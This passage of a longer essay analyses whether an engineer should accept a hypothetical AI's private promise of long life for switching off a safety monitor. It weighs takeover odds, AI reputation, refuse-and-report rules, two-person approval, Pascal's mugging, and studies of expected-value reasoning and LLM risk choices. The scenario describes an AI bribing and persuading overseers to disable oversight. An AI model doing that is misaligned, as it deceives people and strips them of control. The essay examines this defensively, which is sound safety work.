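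Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that a victorious AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, but gives perhaps a 20% chance that this wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was in a hurry or racing against others. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI would be motivated enough to keep people alive. Including deaths from the takeover itself, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader who accepted the structure of this argument puts the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, with most of that coming from the possibility that aliens might one day pay to have humans alive.

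These estimates rest on judgement and differ too widely to settle the question. A 2024 LessWrong post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?*, calls the debate "unresolved".

### A reputation with other powers

The AI might also keep its promise to show others that it can be trusted. One LessWrong reader argued that a superintelligence might someday meet alien superintelligences, which would be wary of trading with an AI that had betrayed its helpers. It might take millions of years to be sure that none existed. Since keeping its promise to the engineer would take almost none of the AI's resources, even a small chance of future trade could make it worthwhile.

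This argument works only if the aliens learn about a secret bargain and care how the AI treated somebody who couldn't check its promises. They may care only about how it treats partners who can check them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that European powers broke their treaties with Native Americans despite any effect on their reputations.

The AI might have a better reason to keep its promise early on, while it still needed human allies. It could reward the first helpers publicly to attract more. An engineer who saw this should raise k somewhat, but the rewards would show only how the AI behaves while it needs help.

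### Caring about everyone is not a reason to accept

Greenblatt's 70% can't simply replace k in the engineer's calculation, because a kind AI might also extend the lives of people who refused to help.

The table gives the AI a 50% chance of winning, whatever the engineer does, and a 90% chance of being able to extend life. The prize is 1,400 years. The table also assumes that an AI that cared enough to keep people alive would extend their lives, although Greenblatt's estimate covers only survival. The other percentages are illustrative.

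| View of the victorious AI | Chance it rewards a helper | Chance it does the same for a refuser | Extra chance from accepting, overall | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No honour and no reason to pay | 0.1% | 0% | 0.045% | 0.6 years |
| Sometimes pays, for its reputation | 10% | 0% | 4.5% | 63 years |
| Cares a little about everyone | 70% | 70% | 0% | none |
| Cares about everyone and slightly favours helpers | 75% | 70% | 2.25% | 31.5 years |

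For a career worth five happy years, the break-even probability is 5/1,400, or about 0.36%. A selfish engineer should therefore refuse in the first and third cases and accept in the other two.

If the AI in the first row promised a million years, the 0.045% chance would be worth 450 expected years. An engineer who counted every year equally would then accept the offer, even though the AI breaks its promises 999 times in 1,000. To refuse, the engineer would need a lower k for larger promises, a ceiling on the value of life, a threshold for ignoring small chances, or a fixed rule of refusal.

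### Rules adopted in advance

The used-car example suggests one reason to adopt a rule of refusing. Someone known to pay for unverifiable promises attracts more of them, mostly from people who don't intend to keep them, while con artists have little reason to approach someone known to refuse. Paying once can therefore make later offers less trustworthy, an effect that a calculation about a single offer leaves out.

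A rule of refusing and reporting protects the engineer better than a rule of refusing alone. If nobody reports such offers, the AI loses nothing by trying every engineer. Suppose instead that the engineer will either comply or report the offer to their employer, and that the AI gains 1 unit if the monitor is switched off and loses 10 if it is reported. Asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of compliance is above 10/11, or about 91%, so the AI probably won't ask an engineer who might do either.

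The rule deters offers only if the AI expects the engineer to follow it. An employer can help by requiring two people to approve any change to a monitor. This also counters an argument Shulman expects AIs to use, that somebody else will accept if you don't. If any one of ten engineers could switch off the monitor, and each independently had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is about 89%. If two had to agree, it would fall to about 62%. The argument also weakens the AI's promise, since an AI with plenty of willing helpers has less reason to reward any particular one.

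A rule is hardest to follow when an offer seems good enough to justify an exception. In the money pump against discounting, sticking to a plan meant taking a step that was clearly terrible. The engineer who refuses the AI, by contrast, keeps a job, a normal lifespan and whatever chance of a longer life already existed. The apparent loss from refusing depends on the AI's own account of what it will do.

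### Arguments you cannot refute

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a more general form of refusal in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). It begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if they don't like it, but Alexander thinks most people are wise not to.

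He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about cosmic catastrophes. The books seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, then Velikovsky's replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that in subjects he knew little about, his finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. He lists Pascal's mugging among the ideas that clever people can't refute but sensibly don't act on.

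Suppose an AI that meant to keep its promise could always convince the engineer that it would, and an AI that meant to break it could do the same 99% of the time. An engineer who starts with k at 1 in 1,000 and then hears a convincing argument should raise it only to about 1 in 990. The more persuasive a dishonest AI could be, the less a convincing argument should raise k. The engineer can therefore admit to having no answer to the argument and still refuse.

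Alexander applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he doesn't know well. In most cases he trusts his own reasoning. Convincing arguments for false conclusions are most common when the subject is distant and abstract, because experience can't correct mistakes there. What a superintelligence will want after it takes power is an extreme example. By contrast, if the AI says that the monitor has a bug on a particular line of code, the engineer can check the code.

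### What refusal costs when the offer is honest

An engineer who follows a fixed rule of refusal will sometimes turn down an offer worth taking. With a 50% chance that the AI wins and a 90% chance that it can extend life, a completely reliable promise of 1,400 years is worth 630 expected years, so refusing it to save a career worth five years is a very large mistake. Even a selfish engineer who couldn't tell honest offers from dishonest ones would do better to accept them all than to refuse them all if more than about 0.8% were honest. That share depends partly on the rule, since dishonest offers become more common when people accept them.

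Threats are easier to handle than offers. If everyone refuses to give in to threats, people have little reason to make them, and nobody is worse off without them. But honest offers would disappear along with dishonest ones if everyone refused them all.

Some of this loss would fall on other people. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that an agent with no cooperative options is left only with uncooperative ones. An AI that could never make a deal would have more reason to try to seize power. Redwood Research hopes to bargain with AIs that are too weak to take over, by paying them to reveal their own misbehaviour or to point out security flaws.

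An early experiment suggests that such bargaining is possible. Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, gave the company's Claude 3 Opus model a chance to object to tasks, and in some cases also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated the money. The payment changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objections with Fish did.

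In these deals, unlike the engineer's, people make the offer openly, can check the AI's help, and don't have to trust the AI after it has won. A rule against ever bargaining with an AI would needlessly forbid such deals. Under a narrower rule, the engineer would refuse private offers of a reward for weakening oversight, report them, and leave any negotiation to people authorized to conduct it. Those people could still accept a useful offer on terms they could verify. The engineer would lose the private reward even if the AI would have kept its promise.

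## Whether people who reason by expected value are easier to exploit

A fixed rule of refusal is most useful to people who would otherwise calculate the expected value of each offer. One might suspect that many people in jobs like the engineer's reason this way, and that an AI could easily exploit them. This suspicion combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that technologists reason by expected value more than other people do, and that reasoning this way makes a person easier to exploit.

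Technologists might be only slightly easier to exploit than other people, even if they are more likely to reason by expected value and people who reason that way are easier to persuade. Suppose 30% of technologists and 10% of other people reason by expected value, and an AI's offer of indefinite life would persuade 20% of those who do and 5% of those who don't. The offer would persuade 9.5% of technologists and 6.5% of other people. If expected-value reasoners were no easier to persuade than anyone else, the two rates would be equal.

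These percentages are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. The closest evidence about people who take expected value seriously comes from surveys about cryonics.

### Cryonics on LessWrong

LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays on rationality, has surveyed its members on and off since 2009. The surveys ask whether members have signed up for cryonics and how likely they think an average frozen person is to be revived if no global catastrophe happens first.

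Scott Alexander used the 2013 survey to compare newcomers to the community with experienced members. The newcomers had belonged for less than six months and had earned no karma, the points that members give each other for good contributions. The experienced members had belonged for more than two years and had over 1,000 points.

| | 93 newcomers | 134 experienced members |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of revival | 21% | 15% |
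| Had signed up for cryonics | 0% | 13% |
| Did not want to sign up | 48% | 25% |

The experienced members were more doubtful about cryonics but much more likely to buy it. The difference in their estimates was only marginally significant, but the 2012 survey had shown the same pattern, with experienced members averaging 12% and the others 15%.

Alexander's explanation was that experienced members had learned to take ideas seriously. He imagined a badly run lottery that sells only ten tickets, at $1 each, for a jackpot of $1 million. One man works out that a ticket is worth about $100,000 but doesn't buy any because everyone knows that lotteries are for fools. Another does the same calculation and buys all ten. Alexander thought that the newcomers resembled the first man. He also warned that taking ideas seriously isn't always smart, since people who fall for false proofs are better off ignoring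 them. For the same reason, an AI with a persuasive argument would be dangerous to the second man.

The averages may mislead, however. *LessWrong and cryonics* describes an objection from a reader, Mitchell Porter, who suspected that the doubters and the buyers among the experienced members were different people. Those who had signed up put the chance of revival at 26% on average, and those who hadn't put it at 12%. Another reader separated the members with at least 1,000 points by what they planned to do:

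| Position on cryonics | Members | Median estimate of revival |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to sign up | 32 | 1% |
| Still considering it | 44 | 5% |
| Wanted to, but hadn't yet | 29 | 25% |
| Had signed up | 18 | 21.5% |

On these figures, the optimists bought cryonics and the pessimists didn't, as with most products, so we don't need to assume that the buyers had a special habit of taking ideas seriously.

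Porter's objection doesn't explain why none of the newcomers had signed up, even though they gave revival a fairly high chance. The simplest explanation is that they hadn't had time, since signing up takes money and paperwork and they had known the community for 1.3 months on average. *LessWrong and cryonics* also suggests that the older members included more committed transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Many later members had arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and may have been closer to the general public.

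The same page combines 3,920 responses from the surveys between 2009 and 2014. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, interest in cryonics correlated at 0.27 with the estimated chance of revival, but at only 0.06 with karma. Experience on the forum is therefore a poor predictor of interest in cryonics, although karma is a crude measure of experience.

### Later surveys and computer workers

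In the 2016 Less Wrong survey, 47 of 2,565 respondents had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. That is under 2%, but the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* calculates that it is about 50,000 times the worldwide rate. Respondents who had signed up or were considering it gave higher odds of revival than the rest, contrary to Alexander's earlier finding.

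The 2023 survey produced a less tidy pattern, which *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* summarises:

| Position in 2023 | Median estimate of revival |
|---|---|
| Had signed up | 17.5% |
| Wanted to, but kept putting it off | 30% |
| Considering it | 10% |
| Not interested | 5% |

The procrastinators were more optimistic than the people who had signed up. Only 24 respondents had signed up, so the 17.5% is a rough figure, but beliefs about the odds clearly don't explain most of the difference between buyers and non-buyers. One commenter suggested that age explains some of it, because young people have less money, have less reason to expect an early death, and can hope the technology will improve before they need it.

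These surveys offer some support for the idea that technologists are unusual. In 2016, people who worked with computers were more interested in cryonics than people in most other fields. A 2021 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, found the same thing, according to *Interest in biostasis much more than you wanted to know*. Interest was also higher among younger and non-religious readers.

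But an interest in cryonics isn't the same as a habit of calculating expected value. In the 2016 survey, statisticians, who presumably understand expected value at least as well as computer workers, were less interested than they were. Biologists and neuroscientists were also less interested, perhaps because they know more about what freezing does to a brain. Programmers may be more interested because they are more optimistic about technology. Both surveys reached only people who already read these sites, so they can't show how technologists in general compare with other people.

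### Why cryonics is a poor test

In 2023, the median estimate among respondents who had bought cryonics was about a one in six chance, so they were taking an ordinary gamble with a large prize, not betting on a tiny chance. Yudkowsky had complained that people mistake such gambles for Pascal's wager. Someone can accept odds of one in six and still refuse a mugger who offers one in 10 quadrillion.

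The surveys also show how rarely people on LessWrong act on a simple expected-value calculation. Suppose signing up costs as much as one happy year is worth, and a successful revival brings 1,000 more. The break-even probability is then 0.1%. The respondents who weren't interested gave a median chance of 5%, 50 times as high. If every respondent had counted years equally and followed the calculation, nearly all would have signed up, but fewer than one in 20 had.

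Some of the others may have doubted that they would enjoy life after revival, a worry that one commenter on the 2023 figures called common. Others may think that extra years, however many, would add little value. Either way, knowing about expected value hasn't led most members of this forum to buy the best-known survival offer.

To find out who is easy to exploit, researchers would need to offer something they knew to be worthless and see who paid for it. Cryonics doesn't provide that test, because a company that freezes its customers as agreed, and admits that revival may never be possible, hasn't cheated anyone.

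### Long shots and the general public

People who never calculate an expected value also pay for tiny chances. A Powerball ticket costs $2 and has about one chance in 292 million of winning the jackpot. If we ignore tax, smaller prizes and the risk of sharing the jackpot, the ticket is worth its price only when the jackpot exceeds about $584 million. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would refuse to play in most draws, and so avoid a bad deal that millions of others accept.

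Psychologists often explain the appeal of lotteries with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. As *Kahneman’s Insights for Climate Risks* explains, the theory replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is generally too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Three of Kahneman and Tversky's own questions, with prizes in Israeli pounds, show the effect:

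| Choice | What most people preferred |
|---|---|
| 5 for sure, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 | The gamble (72%) |
| Losing 5 for sure, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 | The sure loss (83%) |
| A 2-in-1,000 chance of 3,000, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 6,000 | The larger prize (73%) |

The two options in each row have the same expected value, so someone maximising expected money would have no preference. Most people preferred a small chance of a large prize but paid to avoid a small chance of a large loss. The last row matters most for Pascal's mugging because it shows that when both chances were tiny, most people cared more about the size of the prize than about halving the odds, which would help a mugger.

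A formula shows how much easier this could make it to exploit someone. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu fitted people's choices with the weight

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where p is the true probability, and δ and γ vary from person to person. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* applies their median values, 0.77 and 0.44, to a chance of one in a million. The weight is about 0.002, so a typical person would treat the chance as roughly 2,000 times higher than it is. For the participant with the most extreme values, it would be about 30,000 times higher.

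The table uses the median values to show how long a life the AI would have to promise someone who counts every year equally and stakes their 40 remaining years on the offer.

| True chance of delivery | Weight in the formula | Life needed to tempt an expected-value reasoner | Life needed to tempt someone who uses these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 4,000 years | about 430 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 400,000 years | about 3,000 years |
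| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 40 million years | about 23,000 years |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | about 1 in 14 million | 400 quadrillion years | about 570 million years |

On these figures, an expected-value reasoner is much harder to exploit than an ordinary person. But the lower rows are extrapolations, because, as *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction* notes, researchers haven't measured the weights for probabilities below 1%. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people sometimes give a very unlikely event too much weight and sometimes ignore it. Someone who ignores it gives the mugger nothing, and is doing informally what probability discounting recommends.

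The evidence for chances above 1% is also mixed. *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting* reports an experiment in which people valued a gamble above its expected winnings in only 45% of cases when the chance of winning was 25% or less, though most of them did so when the chance was 1%.

How people learn the odds also matters. *Experience and rationality under risk* found that people overweighted rare outcomes less when they learned the odds by drawing samples than when they read the probabilities. The engineer can't draw samples of AIs that have taken over the world, and has only the AI's description of the prize.

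### What people pay for the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game gives players tiny chances of enormous prizes, but people bidding real money for a single game typically offer less than twice the smallest prize, or under $4 if the smallest prize is $2. Capping the number of tosses makes the expected value finite but hardly changes the bids. One explanation is that people judge the game by its median result, which is small however large the rare prizes are, because half of all games end on the first toss.

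People who buy lottery tickets still won't pay more for the St. Petersburg game. *A New Pricing Theory That Solves the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2020) attributes the difference partly to price. If players ignored every outcome with a probability below roughly that of winning a Powerball jackpot, the game would be worth 28 ducats, which is a lot to risk when they will probably win only 2 or 4. A lottery ticket costs only $2 and draws attention to one huge prize.

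If price matters this much, what the engineer is asked to stake may matter more than the odds the AI offers. Paying a few dollars for a chance at endless life is like buying a lottery ticket, and many people might do it without any arithmetic. Staking a career is closer to paying a high price to play a St. Petersburg game, which most people refuse to do.

Expert knowledge doesn't seem to raise the bids. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, had experts and novices bid on several versions of the game. Both groups followed a simple rule proposed by the psychologist Michel Treisman, which is to work out the average number of tosses in a game and bid the prize for a game of that length. In the standard game the average is two tosses, so the bid would be $4. The result is old and concerns small sums of money, but it suggests that people can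 understand expected value and still not let it decide what they pay.

### Cognitive reflection and gambling

Shane Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) comes closer to measuring how reasoning style affects risky choices. Frederick gave more than 3,000 people three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did best of the groups he tested, averaging 2.18 correct answers out of three.

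Frederick then compared people who got all three questions right with people who got none right, using hypothetical gambles:

| Choice | Gambled, none right | Gambled, all right |
|---|---|---|
| $500 for sure, or a 15% chance of $1 million | 31% | 60% |
| $100 for sure, or a 3% chance of $7,000 | 8% | 21% |
| Losing $100 for sure, or a 3% chance of losing $7,000 | 63% | 28% |

In every row, the high scorers were more likely to choose the option with the higher expected value. This is some evidence that technically minded people lean towards expected value, if the MIT students are typical of them. But 40% of the high scorers still took the $500 over the first gamble, which has an expected value of $150,000. Only about a fifth accepted the 3% chance of $7,000, although its expected value was twice the sure payment. The chances in Pascal's mugging are also far smaller than 3%.

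High scorers were also somewhat more willing on average to take gambles worth less than the sure gain, so they weren't simply choosing the option with the higher expected value. They may just have been more comfortable with risk when they stood to gain.

Later work has found a weaker effect. Lau Lilleholt's 2019 meta-analysis of studies on cognitive ability and risk aversion found that people with higher ability were slightly less averse to risk when choosing between possible gains, but found no relationship when the choices involved losses. Ola Andersson and colleagues showed in 2016 that random mistakes can produce a false link between ability and risk aversion. If people who find the task harder make more errors, they will look more cautious or more daring depending on which gambles the experimenter included.

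Reflection may also protect people. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz found in 2009 that high scorers on the same test were less prone to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one part of it. An AI's promise depends on several conditions all being met, and a vivid account of life after the takeover may make the whole story feel more likely than any one of them. On this evidence, people who reflect are more willing to take a good gamble and better at noticing when a story depends on too many conditions.

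### Bankman-Fried and Altman

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, often comes up in discussions of this kind. In 2022 he talked with the economist Tyler Cowen about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. He was willing to play, and to keep playing double or nothing. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is about 1.22, but the chance that any Earth survives is about 1 in 840.

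A much smaller game shows why few people would recommend this strategy. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), about 60 people started with $25 and bet on a coin that they knew would land heads 60% of the time. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected winnings would stake everything on heads every time. After ten tosses, this player would have an expected wealth of six times the starting amount but a 99.4% chance of having lost everything. The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, would stake 20% each time. Most participants played poorly and failed to see how valuable the game was, because they did too little careful calculation rather than because they were attached to expected value.

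A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. His case may show that someone who reasons by expected value can be dangerous to others, since he misused the money of his exchange's customers, but it doesn't show that he was easy to deceive. He knew the odds when he accepted Cowen's game, and he was talking about the good of the whole world, as an impartial reasoner would, rather than his own survival. His remarks are also famous mainly because his company collapsed, and nobody has counted the people who hold similar views and live quietly.

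In 2018, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Sam Altman had paid $10,000 to join a waiting list at Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains well enough for someone to upload them later. The procedure would kill the customer, so Nectome meant it for people who were already dying. Altman told the magazine that he assumed his brain would be uploaded. At the time, he ran Y Combinator, an investment firm that had backed Nectome.

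The deposit was refundable, so the main cost was lost interest, about $500 a year at 5%. If Altman valued 1,000 extra years at even $10,000 each, a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting them would have justified a year on the list. He may not have made this calculation. The deposit shows that one prominent technologist took uploading seriously, but not whether he would pay for a promise he had no reason to believe.

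### Advice from language models

People may also leave the calculation to a language model. Millions now ask such models for personal financial advice, according to *AI Financial Advice* (2026). If the models reason by expected value, their users could end up making decisions that way too, even if they wouldn't on their own.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much like a perfect expected-value calculator. The correlation with the calculator's choices was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading models of this kind, below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for people. The human figure is low partly because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

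In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value. Nearly all gave a modest, finite answer, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on a setting that controls randomness. But when the researchers capped the game at 20 tosses, at least 25 of the models bid its exact expected value of $21. Many therefore offered more for the capped game than for the original, which is at least as good. Their caution in the original game seems to depend on its infinite expected value, so a mugger who keeps every number finite, as Bostrom's does, could get around it.

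Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that newer AI models generally chose closer to expected value than older ones, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often treated a realistic scenario as a set of numbers. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, especially on behalf of a person. It valued an even chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, at about 9.1 when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol also became more cautious as the sums grew, and valued a gamble worth $10 million on average at about 8% less than that.

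All of these gambles had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues leave gambles with very small chances of extreme payoffs for later work, so nobody can yet infer from their results how a model would advise someone facing Pascal's mugger.

People follow such advice only partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from an AI and could revise their own. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

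Advice can also have no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with a person. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how much they chose to give.

An engineer who asked a model about the AI's offer would therefore probably give its answer some weight. A different model might warn them that the promise was worthless, but the same AI, or a copy of it, would have an interest in the engineer accepting.

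### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how people reason and then tests whether they can be exploited with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes fairly close. Participants in the United States, Britain and India divide a hypothetical sum ($1,000 for the Americans) between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher possible rewards, while an AI argues for one of the two. But a risky fund can be a sensible choice, so a person who follows the AI hasn't necessarily been exploited.

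Researchers could run a better test by recruiting software engineers and people in other jobs, giving each of them $20 to keep, and using a set of ordinary gambles to measure how closely they follow expected value. They would then ask a random half to write down the expected value of each later offer before deciding. The assignment should be random because people who like calculating may also differ from others in wealth, trust in technology, and many other ways. If calculation itself makes people easier to exploit, the group told to calculate should pay more often.

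Next, an AI would ask each participant for $5 in return for a much larger payment that the researchers knew would never come. The promised amount would vary between participants, from $100 to $1 million, but the evidence for it would be equally weak. The main measure would be how much faster the share of participants who pay rises with the promised amount among those who reason by expected value than among those who don't. An expected-value reasoner who trusts all the promises equally should be far more tempted by the largest than by the smallest, while someone who applies a leverage penalty should be no more tempted by it.

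The researchers would also need to include some honest offers worth taking. Otherwise, a participant who refused everything would look wise, even though that person might also refuse a good offer, such as a good pension. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who pay, they would need about 690 people in each half.

Such an experiment would involve deceiving people, so the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards and return the money. The stakes in Pascal's mugging would also be hard to reproduce. Few participants would believe that a university might pay them $1 million, and fewer still that it could give them a thousand years of life. Researchers could describe an AI that claims to have that power, but participants would then be answering a hypothetical question, and they may be more willing to risk their careers in a hypothetical than in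 real life.
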